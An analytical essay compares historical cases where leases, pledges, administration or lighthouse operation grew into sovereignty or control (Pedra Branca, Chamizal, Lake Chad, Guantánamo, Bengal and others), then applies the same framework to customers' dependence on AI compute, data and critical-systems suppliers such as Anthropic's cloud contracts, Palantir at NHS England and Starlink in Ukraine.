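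The evidence from Malaysia itself was more damaging. In 1978 its High Commission asked for clearance for a survey vessel "to enter Singapore territorial waters" and inspect tide gauges, including one at Horsburgh lighthouse. Malaysia's maps also printed "Singapore" under Pedra Branca. Malaysia said the label could be read in different ways, but it also appeared under another island that was unquestionably Singapore's, and it did not appear on Pulau Pisang, a Johor island where Singapore also ran a lighthouse. If the label had only shown who ran the lighthouse, Pulau Pisang would presumably have had it too.

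The judges concluded that the positions of the two states had gone through a "convergent evolution" and that sovereignty had passed to Singapore by 1980, the year of the critical date. In December 1979 Malaysia had published a map showing the island in Malaysian waters, and on 14 February 1980 Singapore responded with the first formal protest in the island's history.

### Twelve votes to four, and Middle Rocks

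The Court awarded Pedra Branca to Singapore by twelve votes to four. It awarded Middle Rocks, two clusters of rock 0.6 nautical miles to the south, to Malaysia by fifteen votes to one. South Ledge is above water only at low tide, and the Court awarded it to whichever state owns the waters around it, without saying which state that was.

Middle Rocks had the same history as Pedra Branca up to 1844. Singapore argued that the rocks went with the island, but the judges found that none of the conduct that had transferred title to Pedra Branca applied to them. Johor had made no more use of Middle Rocks than of the island, but an owner's neglect was not enough to transfer title. Malaysia kept the rocks because Singapore had not acted as sovereign there and Johor had not disclaimed them in writing.

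### Pulau Pisang, where Johor had written terms

Johor's sovereignty over Pulau Pisang, in the Strait of Malacca, has never been in doubt, though the lighthouse there began much as Horsburgh did. In 1885 the ruler of Johor agreed to grant the British a plot of land and a road up from the beach. The British built the lighthouse, and in 1900 the two sides completed the grant by signing and sealing a five-page indenture, a deed that bound them both. Johor entered it in its registry of deeds. The British could use the land only for the lighthouse, and the Sultan could repossess it if they failed to keep the light in good order.

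In 1953, the Colonial Secretary found the deed in the Johor registry while preparing his letter and wrote that the status of Pulau Pisang was "quite clear". He did not need to ask Johor about it, so there was no risk that a Johor official would answer wrongly. He found no such deed for Pedra Branca. Written terms can protect an owner long after their negotiators have died, because later officials can look them up.

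That lesson is plausible, but two islands are too few to prove it. Pulau Pisang is much larger and has a small population, so Johor had more reason to care about it. An owner who cares about a place is more likely to demand a deed and more likely to object later, as Malaysia did in 1968 when it asked Singapore to take down its flag there. That attention may have protected the island more than the deed did. The judgment also doesn't record any military station on Pulau Pisang or plan to enlarge it, so nobody knows whether the deed would have preserved the owner's title if Singapore had tried either. Under the Court's test, even an owner with a deed could lose its title by staying silent for long enough.

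Lathrop (2008), in *Sovereignty over Pedra Branca/Pulau Batu Puteh, Middle Rocks and South Ledge*, points out that the Court repeatedly used Pulau Pisang as a comparison. Malaysia had complained about the flag there but had not done so at Pedra Branca, and this difference counted against it in the Pedra Branca case. A government that objects in one place may therefore make its silence elsewhere look more like consent.

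### The dissents

*Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Simma and Abraham* had no major criticism of the legal test but denied that the evidence met it. The judges argued that a lighthouse operator has a duty to help prevent accidents at sea, and that visitors to a tiny island would naturally ask the operator's permission to land. The few remaining acts were minor and came shortly before 1980. They called this "a very meagre harvest" and feared that the judgment would become a dangerous precedent.

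A state can do very little on a rock 137 metres long, and in some earlier disputes over small islands, judges accepted slight acts as enough to establish sovereignty. Simma and Abraham distinguished those cases because the islands had no established owner, so the judges only had to decide which side had done more. Where an island has an owner, another state's acts matter only because they give the owner something to consent to, and the island's small size is no reason to accept weaker proof of consent. The owner therefore keeps the island, even if this makes it almost impossible to lose through silence. Their argument about Singapore's acts is strong, but they did not deal with Malaysia's maps.

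Dugard, in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard*, discussed the maps and thought that "Singapore" might refer only to the lighthouse. Malaysia had appointed Dugard to the bench for this case, as each side may when none of its nationals is a judge there. Dugard compared Malaysia to a landlord who expects no reports from a tenant and politely asks permission before visiting. Singapore never published the 1953 letter and flew an ensign on the island instead of its national flag, so Malaysia could hardly have accepted a claim that Singapore had not made public.

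Dugard also found it hard to tell what rule the majority had applied. The judges wrote of "evolving views" and a "developing understanding", which Dugard took to mean a tacit agreement. But an agreement requires both sides to intend it, and neither side had argued the case on that basis. Lathrop reads the judgment the same way and concludes that it appears to make such agreements easier to prove.

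Some judges in the majority had doubts too. Judge Bennouna was "not entirely convinced" by all of the reasoning (*Declaration of Judge Bennouna*, 2008). Judge Ranjeva held that the Sultan could not validly have acquiesced, given Johor's relations with the British Crown, and relied instead on Malaysia's conduct after the colonial period (*Declaration of Judge Ranjeva*, 2008). The Temenggong's remark about depending wholly on the English supports Ranjeva's point, but relying on the later period leaves only about two decades of conduct to justify the transfer. Judge Parra-Aranguren, who cast the fourth vote against Singapore, considered the period of Singapore's acts "far too short", as Tanaka reports (*Separate Opinion of Judge Parra-Aranguren*, 2008).

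### When did sovereignty pass?

The Court gave no exact date, saying only that sovereignty had passed "by 1980". Neither dissent rests on this. Simma and Abraham observed that nobody could work out the date but called this unimportant, and Dugard objected to the lack of a legal rule. The missing date is also consistent with the requirement of certainty, because people can be sure that a change has happened without knowing when.

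The date does matter for judging Malaysia's response, however. In April 1978 a Malaysian foreign ministry official told a Singaporean diplomat that the government was "somewhat upset" that Singapore was flying its flag over the island and had turned away Malaysian boats. The official added that Malaysia would write to claim sovereignty. The judges described the conversation but still concluded that Malaysia "did not respond in any way" to Singapore's acts as sovereign. The complaint was in time only if Malaysia still had title to the island. Without a date for the loss of title, we can't tell whether Malaysia was late or the Court gave the warning too little weight.

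### Was the 1953 letter a decision point?

In 1953 Singapore asked Johor directly about the status of the island, and Johor would probably have kept the island if it had claimed sovereignty in its reply. The letter can therefore look like a decision point that one official missed.

But Singapore had asked for information, not consent. If the Acting State Secretary had never replied, the British would have gone on running the lighthouse, and Singapore could still have installed its relay station in 1977. The Court held that the reply did not transfer anything, and it dismissed the objection that he lacked the authority to write it on the grounds that he was only supplying information. On the Court's account, then, he was not making a decision. He did have an unusually good opportunity to object, because the question was in writing and named the island, and he had three months to answer.

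It is less clear whether he failed to see what was at stake. According to an interim reply, he was expected to consult the lands commissioner, the chief surveyor and the archives. Dugard suspected from this choice of advisers, and from the word "ownership", that the official had treated the matter as one of private property. Simma and Abraham thought the official had made a mistake, since on the Court's own reasoning Johor still had title in 1953. A more charitable explanation is that he may have searched properly, found no deed and concluded that Johor had no claim. The rulers had given their consent in 1844 in a pair of friendly letters, so he might well have found nothing in the registry.

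Dugard believed that this one sentence influenced how the Court read everything that followed. Without it, the majority would have had only the maps, the requests for permission and a few acts from the 1970s. These probably would not have been enough to show "clearly and without any doubt" that sovereignty had passed.

### Malaysia's later attempts to reopen the case

Before the case began, the two countries had agreed to treat the judgment as final. The Court's Statute nevertheless allows a state to apply for revision if it discovers a decisive new fact within ten years of the judgment. Malaysia applied in February 2017, relying on documents from British archives. That June it also asked the judges to interpret their ruling, as the Court's *Malaysia requests an interpretation of the Judgment of 23 May 2008* (2017) records. It withdrew both requests in May 2018, soon after Mahathir Mohamad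 returned as prime minister, so the judges never ruled on the new documents. The ten-year limit ran out the same month.

Malaysia later set up a royal commission of inquiry into how its governments had handled the dispute. In August 2026 the Court of Appeal adjourned a hearing of Mahathir's appeal in a case connected with the island because his lawyer wanted to submit the commission's report as fresh evidence, according to The Star's *Lawyer files bid to add RCI report as fresh evidence* (2026). The judges allowed two weeks for the application, according to Awani's *Pulau Batu Puteh* (2026).

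Elsewhere, the two governments put even technical changes in writing. CNA's *Singapore, Malaysia ink supplementary agreement to update Johor Strait maritime boundary coordinates* (2026) describes an agreement that, according to Singapore's foreign ministry, does not alter the boundary.

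## Limited rights that stayed limited, or needed a formal act to grow

In 1911 the United States claimed part of the city of El Paso, Texas, arguing in part that it had held the land for decades. Three commissioners, one of them American, rejected that argument because Mexico had kept objecting, mostly by letter, even though it did not govern the land.

### Chamizal: why diplomatic notes were enough

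The Chamizal was a tract of about 600 acres beside the Rio Grande. Treaties of 1848 and 1853 had made the river the boundary, but it then shifted south into Mexico. El Paso spread over the new ground on the north bank, while Ciudad Juárez, on the south bank, lost land. By 1911 about 6,000 of El Paso's 40,000 people lived on the tract, according to an editorial in the American Journal of International Law, *The Chamizal Arbitration Award* (1911).

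The 1848 treaty allowed no change to the boundary without the express and free consent of both nations, so Mexico argued that the boundary had stayed where surveyors marked it in 1852. Despite this clause, a majority of the commissioners disagreed, because a convention of 1884 had adopted the usual rule that a boundary moves with a river that shifts gradually.

As a fallback, the United States claimed the tract by prescription. The Comisión Internacional de Límites' *Sentencia pronunciada por el Tribunal Arbitral* (1911) summarises the US case as continuous, quiet and undisputed possession since 1848. But Mexico had disputed it. The National Park Service's *Century of Conflict* reports that a flood in 1864 pushed the river further into Mexico, and that in 1866 President Benito Juárez's representative raised sovereignty over the land with the US Secretary of State. Mexico's minister in Washington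 took up a further complaint in 1874. In 1895 Mexico put the claim of a displaced landowner, Pedro Ignacio García, before a boundary commission that the two countries had created in 1889.

Eugène Lafleur, the Canadian jurist who presided in 1911, explained why Mexico's written protests were enough. In private law, an owner can sue to stop someone else from gaining title through long possession. A state cannot do that until a tribunal exists, and Mexico had brought its claim within a reasonable time after one did. Mexico also did not have to try to retake the land, since that would have led to violence, and Lafleur would not blame it for choosing "the milder forms of protest".

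The American commissioner, General Anson Mills, also voted against his own government on prescription, according to the minutes Wagner enclosed in *The Secretary of the Chamizal Agency to the Secretary of state*.

Lafleur described Mexico's challenge as constant, but it may not have been. Kramer (2016) writes in *A Border Crosses* that after Porfirio Díaz came to power in 1876, Mexico had reason not to press its claim because Díaz was courting the United States. If there was a lull, Mexico did not lose its claim because of it, and the lull was short compared with the two centuries in which Spain made no recorded objection over Palmas.

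Mexico defeated the prescription claim but won only part of the tract. Lafleur and the Mexican commissioner gave the United States the land that had built up slowly before the 1864 flood and gave Mexico the rest. Mills protested that nobody could find the 1864 channel any more, and Washington did not carry out the award. The two governments did not agree until 1963 to give effect to it "in today's circumstances", in the words of the International Boundary and Water Commission's *Convention between the United States of America and the United Mexican States*. Mexico's letters had protected its title, but it waited more than half a century for the land.

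### Lake Chad: schools and clinics on another state's land

Nigeria did far more around Lake Chad than Singapore did on Pedra Branca, but it still lost its claim to the villages that Nigerian settlers had founded there. The villages were on the lake bed and islands, on Cameroon's side of a boundary that Britain and France had confirmed in 1931. According to the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Land and Maritime Boundary between Cameroon and Nigeria* (2002), the nearest Nigerian local government supported village clinics and mobile health units from the early 1980s and later paid for classrooms. Nigerian authorities also collected taxes in some of the settlements, and in 1981 a Nigerian court decided a case involving residents of Darak, one of the villages.

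The judges accepted that running public health services, schools, police and courts would normally count as acts of a sovereign. But Cameroon already had title under the boundary agreements, so these acts could matter only if Cameroon had acquiesced in them.

Cameroonian officials visited the area every year from 1982 to 1985, Cameroon's 1984 census covered 18 of the villages, and some of the villages voted in its presidential elections. Nigerian administrators and troops moved in from 1987, and Cameroon largely lost control. It complained about particular incidents, such as the takeover of a fisheries training station, but not about the wider situation developing around them.

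The International Court of Justice found that Cameroon had not acquiesced in Nigeria's gradual takeover, and ordered Nigeria to withdraw its administration and forces from the area. Nigeria was taking part at the time in a joint project to mark the boundary on the ground, based on the existing treaties, so Cameroon could believe that Nigeria was not claiming the land. Nigeria first claimed Darak in a note of 14 April 1994, and Cameroon answered within a week, expressing its "profound shock". An owner can easily lose sight of a takeover this gradual, and a stricter court might have held that against Cameroon.

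This is hard to reconcile with the Pedra Branca judgment six years later. Singapore had not publicly claimed the island before the dispute either, yet Malaysia still lost it. Kohen and Hébié consider the two rulings consistent because in both the judges looked for the owner's consent. The facts also differed, since Cameroon had a treaty line and had never disowned the villages, whereas Johor had stated in a letter that it did not claim Pedra Branca. Crawford thinks that an owner loses title only through a total or near-total absence of sovereign activity, and that Malaysia lost the island only because of that letter. He was counsel for the losing side in both cases.

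The same judgment covered the Bakassi peninsula, which Cameroon had governed only occasionally. Crawford attributes this to a lack of resources. The Court did not treat it as abandonment, so a poor state can keep its land without matching its neighbour's spending.

### Guantánamo: title for Cuba, control for the United States

Cuba leased Guantánamo Bay to the United States in 1903, less than a year after independence. It had little choice, because Washington had refused to end its military occupation until Cuba promised it naval bases. In the lease, the United States recognised Cuba's "ultimate sovereignty" over the bay, and Cuba consented to American "complete jurisdiction and control". The United States could use the land only for coaling or naval stations. A treaty of 1934 kept the lease in force until both governments agreed to end it or the United States abandoned the base, so Cuba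 cannot end it alone.

As with the deed for Pulau Pisang, the written terms make it hard to mistake the tenant for the owner. Crawford's rule that activity with the sovereign's consent cannot mature into sovereignty plainly applies here. Cuban governments since the 1959 revolution have also called the lease illegitimate and have declined to cash the annual rent cheques of $4,085, apart from one in 1959.

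None of this gives Cuba any say over what happens at the base. In January 2002 the United States began holding terrorism suspects there, which is hard to count as coaling or running a naval station, the uses the lease allows. Cuba objected, but no international court could hear the complaint without American consent.

Some of the prisoners asked American judges to review their detention. The government argued that they had no constitutional right to a hearing because Cuba was sovereign at Guantánamo. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the US Supreme Court rejected that argument, five to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion accepted that Cuba was formally sovereign but considered who actually controlled the territory. "In every practical sense Guantanamo is not abroad," he wrote. He reasoned that otherwise the government could hand formal sovereignty over a territory to someone else,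 lease the land back with total control, and govern there without being bound by the Constitution.

Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that the Court had departed from a 1950 precedent on German prisoners held abroad, which he read as depending on formal sovereignty. The majority's approach makes it harder for a government to escape its duties through the wording of a lease, but only the prisoners gained from the ruling. It tied American obligations to American control and left Cuba's title as secure as before, and of as little use to Cuba.

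### Cyprus and Bosnia: was annexation still a choice?

In 1878 the Ottoman Empire, beaten by Russia, let two other powers govern parts of its territory. Under a convention with the Sultan, Britain received Cyprus "to be occupied and administered" in return for promising to help defend the empire's Asian lands. Britain agreed to leave if Russia gave back Kars and its other conquests in Armenia. The Treaty of Berlin gave Austria-Hungary the right to occupy and administer Bosnia and Herzegovina, and a convention the next year confirmed that the occupation did not affect the Sultan's sovereignty.

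Both administrators soon behaved as if they would stay. Britain gave Cyprus a legislative council and its own courts. Austria-Hungary introduced conscription in Bosnia in 1881, which set off a revolt in Herzegovina. But neither treated the passage of time as enough to make the territory its own. Austria-Hungary proclaimed the annexation of Bosnia in October 1908, after administering it for thirty years. Britain annexed Cyprus by an Order in Council on 5 November 1914, the day it declared war on the Ottoman Empire.

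The case of Bosnia suggests that these acts were more than paperwork, even though the same people ran each place before and after. The Ottoman title to Bosnia had meant little for thirty years. But in July 1908 the Young Turk revolution restored the Ottoman constitution, and Vienna feared that a new parliament in Constantinople would invite deputies from Bosnia. When Austria-Hungary annexed the province, Ottoman crowds boycotted Austrian goods and Serbia came close to war. In 1909 Austria-Hungary paid 2.5 million Ottoman pounds and gave up its right to keep garrisons in the neighbouring district of Novi Pazar. It would hardly have paid so much if it had expected annexation to change nothing.

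Until it annexed Cyprus in 1914, Britain only administered the island and had no right to give it away. In October 1915, after 37 years in charge, Britain was still prepared to leave, and it offered Cyprus to Greece in return for joining the war. Greece declined.

So annexation was a real choice for the states that made it, but much less of one for the Ottoman government. It could protest, and it bargained for money over Bosnia, but refusing would not have brought back its governors. Turkey recognised the annexation of Cyprus in the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne. Each annexation put a date on the transfer and gave other governments something to react to, but by then the Ottoman government had lost the means to resist.

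### Orkney and Shetland: a pledge that Denmark could not redeem

Some owners keep asking for their land back and still lose it. In 1468 Christian I, king of Denmark and Norway, agreed to marry his daughter to James III of Scotland with a dowry of 60,000 Rhenish florins. Christian did not have the money, so he pledged the Norwegian Crown's rights in Orkney as security for 50,000 florins, and in 1469 he pledged Shetland for another 8,000. A lender is supposed to return pledged property once the borrower pays. Christian told the Shetlanders to pay their taxes to the Scottish king until he or a later king of Norway redeemed the islands.

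In 1472 the Scottish Parliament annexed the earldom of Orkney and the lordship of Shetland to the Crown. The act's wording is narrower than a declaration of sovereignty, though people often describe it as one. James III had acquired the earldom from its holder, William Sinclair, in 1470, and the act barred the Crown from giving the lands away except to a legitimate son of the king. Parliament used this kind of measure to keep royal estates together. The act did not cancel the debt or mention Norway's right to repay it, and Norse law remained in use on the islands until the Scottish Privy Council abolished it in 1611.

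Danish kings tried to redeem the islands several times in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and Scottish governments put them off. The subject came up again when James VI married Anne of Denmark in 1589. The 1667 peace between England and Denmark at Breda left the Danish claim open. Denmark-Norway could offer the money but could not make the Scots take it, and no court could order them to.

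The islands are now British without dispute, although there is no agreed date on which the pledge became sovereignty. The case is uncomfortable for anyone who relies on written terms, because Denmark-Norway lost the islands despite having a document and a right to redeem them. It objected repeatedly, as Mexico did, but Mexico eventually reached a tribunal, while Denmark-Norway depended on the lender's cooperation until it stopped asking. The law was also different in the fifteenth century, so the case is better evidence of how a pledge can fail in practice than of what judges would decide today.

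### Bengal: a company that began by collecting taxes

The English East India Company came to Bengal as a trader. In 1717 the Mughal emperor exempted it from customs duties there in return for 3,000 rupees a year. By 1765 its army had beaten the ruler of Bengal at Plassey and the emperor's forces at Buxar. That August, Emperor Shah Alam II granted the Company the *diwani* of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, the right to collect the land revenue and run the civil courts. The Company agreed to pay the emperor 2.6 million rupees a year. Criminal justice and defence formally stayed with the nawab, the emperor's governor, whom the Company already controlled.

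The *diwani* was an office within the Mughal state and did not make the Company sovereign. At first the Company left the work to Indian deputies. In 1772 it took over revenue collection and moved the treasury to Calcutta, and around the same time it stopped paying the emperor. Its mints kept Shah Alam's name on their coins until 1835, almost thirty years after he died.

The transfer took two battles and a signed grant that the emperor was in no position to refuse, so it was not silent. After 1765, the right to collect taxes gradually turned into government. The emperor could do little about that, but Parliament in London could have stopped it.

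Parliament noticed the Company's expansion in India. In 1767 it required the Company to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year, which gave the state an interest in the revenue. In 1773 the House of Commons resolved that territory won by force or treaty belonged to the state, but Parliament left the Company in charge. The Regulating Act of 1773 created a governor-general and a supreme court in Calcutta. In 1784 Parliament set up a Board of Control to supervise the Company and declared schemes of conquest in India contrary to the nation's wishes, but the conquests continued. In 1813 Parliament affirmed the Crown's "undoubted sovereignty" over the Company's lands, and in 1858, after a major rebellion, it transferred the government of those lands to the Crown.

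Parliament could have ended the Company's rule at each of these acts, but it chose to regulate, partly because the state had come to depend on the money. Repeated review therefore did not keep the revenue right limited, though it did stop the Company from becoming a sovereign in its own right, because Parliament kept insisting that whatever the Company gained belonged to the Crown. The acts settled who would rule Bengal within the British system without addressing whether the emperor or the people of Bengal had agreed.

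### What the modern law rules out

Several of these routes are now closed. Crawford writes that the ban on conquest extends to treaties, so a cession imposed by force is void. Under a 1970 United Nations declaration, other states must not recognise territorial gains made through the threat or use of force. A grant like the one Shah Alam made after losing at Buxar would transfer nothing today, and a wartime annexation like that of Cyprus would be void.

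Self-determination is the right of a people to decide the status of its own territory. Kohen and Hébié explain that this right turned the old colonial titles into titles of administration. A colonial power that had been sovereign now only administered the territory, so its later conduct could no longer strengthen its claim. In 2019, the International Court of Justice applied the principle of self-determination and found that Britain had acted illegally in 1965 when it separated the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius, then a British colony.

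United Nations practice has applied the right of self-determination mainly to peoples under colonial or foreign domination, and living in a disputed place does not by itself make a group a people in this sense. Crawford finds too little state practice to show that a transfer of territory is invalid merely because nobody consulted the inhabitants, and an uninhabited rock like Pedra Branca had no inhabitants to consult.

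The Court applied both limits to gradual change in July 2024, in an advisory opinion on Israel's policies in the Palestinian territory it has occupied since 1967. Israel had formally extended its law to East Jerusalem but had not proclaimed the annexation of the West Bank as a whole. The Court therefore examined how Israel had, over the years, expanded settlements, built roads and the separation wall around them, used natural resources, and applied Israeli law to settlers. It found these policies "designed to remain in place indefinitely" and concluded that they amounted to annexation of large parts of the territory.

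Slowly growing state control helped the Dutch prove sovereignty in the Palmas arbitration, but here a similar accumulation was evidence of a violation, because an occupier holds territory temporarily and cannot acquire it however long it stays. The Court inferred an intention to keep the land from the combined effect of many separate measures, so it did not need a proclamation or a date.

The judges held, by eleven votes to four, that Israel's continued presence was unlawful and had to end as rapidly as possible. Judges Tomka, Abraham and Aurescu voted against this, although they agreed that the settlement and annexation policies were illegal. They argued that unlawful policies did not make the whole presence unlawful, and that the majority had given too little weight to Israel's security. Vice-President Sebutinde dissented more broadly. The opinion is not binding, Israel's government rejected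 it, and Israel stayed in control despite the legal finding, as the party in control had on the Chamizal.

### The cases compared

These selected cases cannot show how often limited rights grow. People remember most of them because somebody quarrelled over the land. A lease that ended on time would rarely reach a court or a history book.

| Place | Right or position at the start | Instrument | Objection | Outcome |
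|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamizal | American possession after the river moved | Boundary treaties of 1848 and 1853; convention of 1884 | Mexican diplomatic notes, then a claim in 1895 | No American title by prescription; commissioners divided the tract in 1911 |
| Lake Chad villages | Nigerian administration on Cameroon's side of the line | Exchange of notes, 1931 | Cameroon protested within a week of Nigeria's first open claim | Cameroon kept its title |
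| Guantánamo | Lease for coaling or naval stations | Agreements of 1903; treaty of 1934 | Cuba rejects the lease and leaves the rent uncashed | Cuba has title; the United States has control |
| Cyprus | British occupation and administration | Convention of 1878 | The two empires were at war; Turkey accepted the loss in 1923 | Britain annexed the island in 1914 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | Austro-Hungarian occupation and administration | Treaty of Berlin, 1878 | Ottoman protest and boycott, settled for money in 1909 | Austria-Hungary annexed the provinces in 1908 |
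| Orkney and Shetland | Pledge for an unpaid dowry | Marriage treaty of 1468; further pledge of 1469 | Repeated Danish attempts to redeem the islands | Scotland kept them; no agreed date of transfer |
| Bengal | Company's right to collect revenue | Imperial grant, 1765 | The emperor had lost the war and could not resist | Company rule, then Crown government from 1858 |
| Occupied Palestinian territory | Military occupation | None; the law of occupation applies | Palestinian and repeated United Nations objections | The Court found unlawful annexation of large parts; Israel remained in control |

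## How limited access to compute, data and critical systems can become control

A ministry or company that lets an AI firm run its computers or hold its records could end up like Cuba at Guantánamo, keeping its rights while someone else makes the decisions. Most customers never come close to this, so it is useful to be able to tell how much control a particular customer has given up.

### Access, dependence and practical control

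A supplier has access when it may use or run something that belongs to someone else, and the owner could end the arrangement fairly easily. The owner is dependent when it could still end the arrangement, but replacing the supplier would take longer than the owner can manage without one. The supplier has practical control when it decides how the thing is used and the owner could not bear the consequences of overruling it.

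The difference between granting access and becoming dependent lies in who can refuse, how long a replacement would take, and what stops working in the meantime. A hospital that needs 18 months to move its patient records to another provider, but can treat patients from paper notes for only two days, is dependent even if its contract lets it leave on a month's notice. If it could switch in a day, it would only have granted access, no matter how many records the provider held.

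The hospital may be able to threaten to leave, and the provider may be able to threaten to stop serving it or raise the price. Dependence doesn't always give a supplier that kind of power. A town depends on its water company, but the law requires the company to keep supplying water and usually limits what it can charge, so the company doesn't run the town. Dependence becomes control when the supplier is free to exploit it, or when the supplier already makes the daily decisions and nobody on the customer's side can check or undo them.

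### Compute: owning chips, reserving them and cutting them off

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, or compute, at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The data miss some owners, so the exact share is uncertain. The share rose through many separate purchases over seven quarters, without anyone deciding that it should.

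Who owns AI chips is a poor guide to who uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading developers and measures their compute as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. The last column draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
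| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX, its parent |

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the three largest users and owned very little of what they used. Epoch AI also uses "owner" loosely, crediting a data centre to a technology company even when outside investors own part of it or lenders hold it as collateral.

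A developer that does not own chips can reserve them for years ahead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its agreements to do so in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic must spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft by May 2033 and $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036, "regardless of actual usage". *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the minimum for Google was about $114.5 billion and that an amended filing raised it to $121.3 billion. Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach.

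A long reservation protects the customer from losing its place to a higher bidder, but the chips stay in another company's building. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers are also its competitors and could "prioritize their own compute needs". The suppliers could also learn about Anthropic's business from its orders. Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic, under agreements that limit them to 12% and 14.99% respectively. According to Zinner, each investor can waive its own limit.

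Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceX is much easier to cut off. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on compute from Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns, under agreements running into 2029. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives a total of "at least $389.9 billion" pledged to four suppliers, but this adds the maximum SpaceX amount to the firm minimums for the other three. About 30% of the total is therefore for compute that SpaceX may never deliver and Anthropic may never have to pay for.

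If SpaceX cancelled its agreements with Anthropic, Anthropic could keep operating but would probably have to train fewer models or serve fewer customers for some months. At full delivery, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, the agreements cost about $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as the average of about $3.3 billion a month that Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. If SpaceX gave notice as soon as it could, the supply would end in April and May 2027. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an investment research newsletter, points out that much of the replacement compute might not have arrived by then. Some $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either depend on conditions, such as a supplier's ability to raise money, or can be terminated, and Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that after September 2027. But Anthropic also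 has firm contracts that will deliver sooner.

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya has described how SpaceX could use its right to cancel. If data centres become scarce, it could end the deal and offer the same chips back at two or three times the price, and Anthropic would have almost no choice but to pay. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that the clause works in both directions, because SpaceX would lose revenue if compute became plentiful and cheap (凤凰网, *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议*, 2026). Bloomberg's identification of Anthropic as the customer that provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter supports his point. But SpaceX asked for the short term, by Musk's own account (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic and SpaceX*, 2026), and Musk once called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" (IBTimes UK, *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, 2026).

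Judged by the three questions, Anthropic depends on SpaceX, but SpaceX does not control it. SpaceX could force up a price, but that would not let it decide what Claude is trained to do. The repricing is also only a prediction, since neither side could give notice before January 2027. And Anthropic became dependent knowingly, since its executives signed each agreement and its lawyers described the risk to prospective shareholders.

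### Data: from a £1 contract to a national platform

In March 2020 NHS England, the body that runs the public health service in England, hired the American data company Palantir for £1. Palantir's Foundry software combined figures on hospital beds, staff and supplies so that officials could manage the response to covid-19. That December NHS England signed a two-year contract with Palantir, worth about £23 million, that covered uses beyond the pandemic. The news website openDemocracy went to court over the lack of public consultation. In 2021 the government promised to consult before extending Palantir's work beyond covid.

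The contract was due to end in December 2022, but NHS England extended it. In June 2023 it gave Palantir another contract without competition, worth about £25 million, to keep the existing services running while they moved to a new national system, the Federated Data Platform. NHS England was still choosing a supplier for that system. In November 2023 it chose a group led by Palantir, for up to £330 million over seven years.

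The supplier's role grew through a series of decisions. Somebody at NHS England could have refused at each step, and the largest contract followed an open competition. But the people who accepted the £1 offer were deciding about an emergency, and by 2023 their successors were deciding what to do about a health service that already ran on Foundry in places. In the June contract, NHS England allowed about a year for the move, which is a rough measure of how long replacement would have taken and is long enough to show dependence.

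It is not clear that dependence won Palantir the bigger contract. Palantir may have made the best bid, and a supplier that has done a job for three years often knows how to do it well. Critics suspected that rivals never had a fair chance, but testing that would require knowing how the bids would have scored if Palantir had never held the earlier contracts.

The data are probably the easiest part to take back. NHS England decides what they may be used for, Palantir may process them only on NHS England's instructions, and the files can be copied to another supplier. The dashboards, the links between hospital systems and the habits of staff who plan operations with the software are much harder to transfer. If Foundry stopped working, hospitals would still have their patient records, which they keep in separate systems, but some would lose the tools they use to manage waiting lists and discharge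 patients.

NHS England granted Palantir access and now depends on it, but still decides what the data are used for. Its position would be worse if only Palantir's engineers understood how the tools worked, because officials could not then check whether their instructions were being followed.

### Critical systems: Starlink in Ukraine

In February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked Elon Musk on Twitter for Starlink terminals, which connect to the internet through SpaceX's satellites. The first ones arrived within days. Ukrainian units came to rely on them to steer drones, direct artillery and stay in touch with headquarters. The US Defense Department did not announce its own contract for the service until June 2023.

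On 24 July 2025, a failure in SpaceX's internal software took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, reported that the service was down along the entire front and that units had flown missions without a video feed. No replacement existed on the same scale. Eutelsat, the European operator of a rival satellite network, had fewer than 1,000 terminals connected in Ukraine that April, compared with roughly 50,000 for Starlink.

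The outage showed how dependent the army was, but nobody at SpaceX used it to obtain anything. A refusal three years earlier is better evidence of control. Ukraine had asked SpaceX to activate coverage as far as Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet. Musk refused, later saying that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. In that case a private supplier decided where a national army could use a system it needed, though Ukraine's commanders still decided almost everything else.

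SpaceX can also choose which users to cut off. In February 2026, at Ukraine's request, it began blocking terminals in the country that the defence ministry had not put on an approved list, and Russian units using smuggled terminals lost their connections. Ukraine had some influence over who was cut off, but it needed SpaceX to act.

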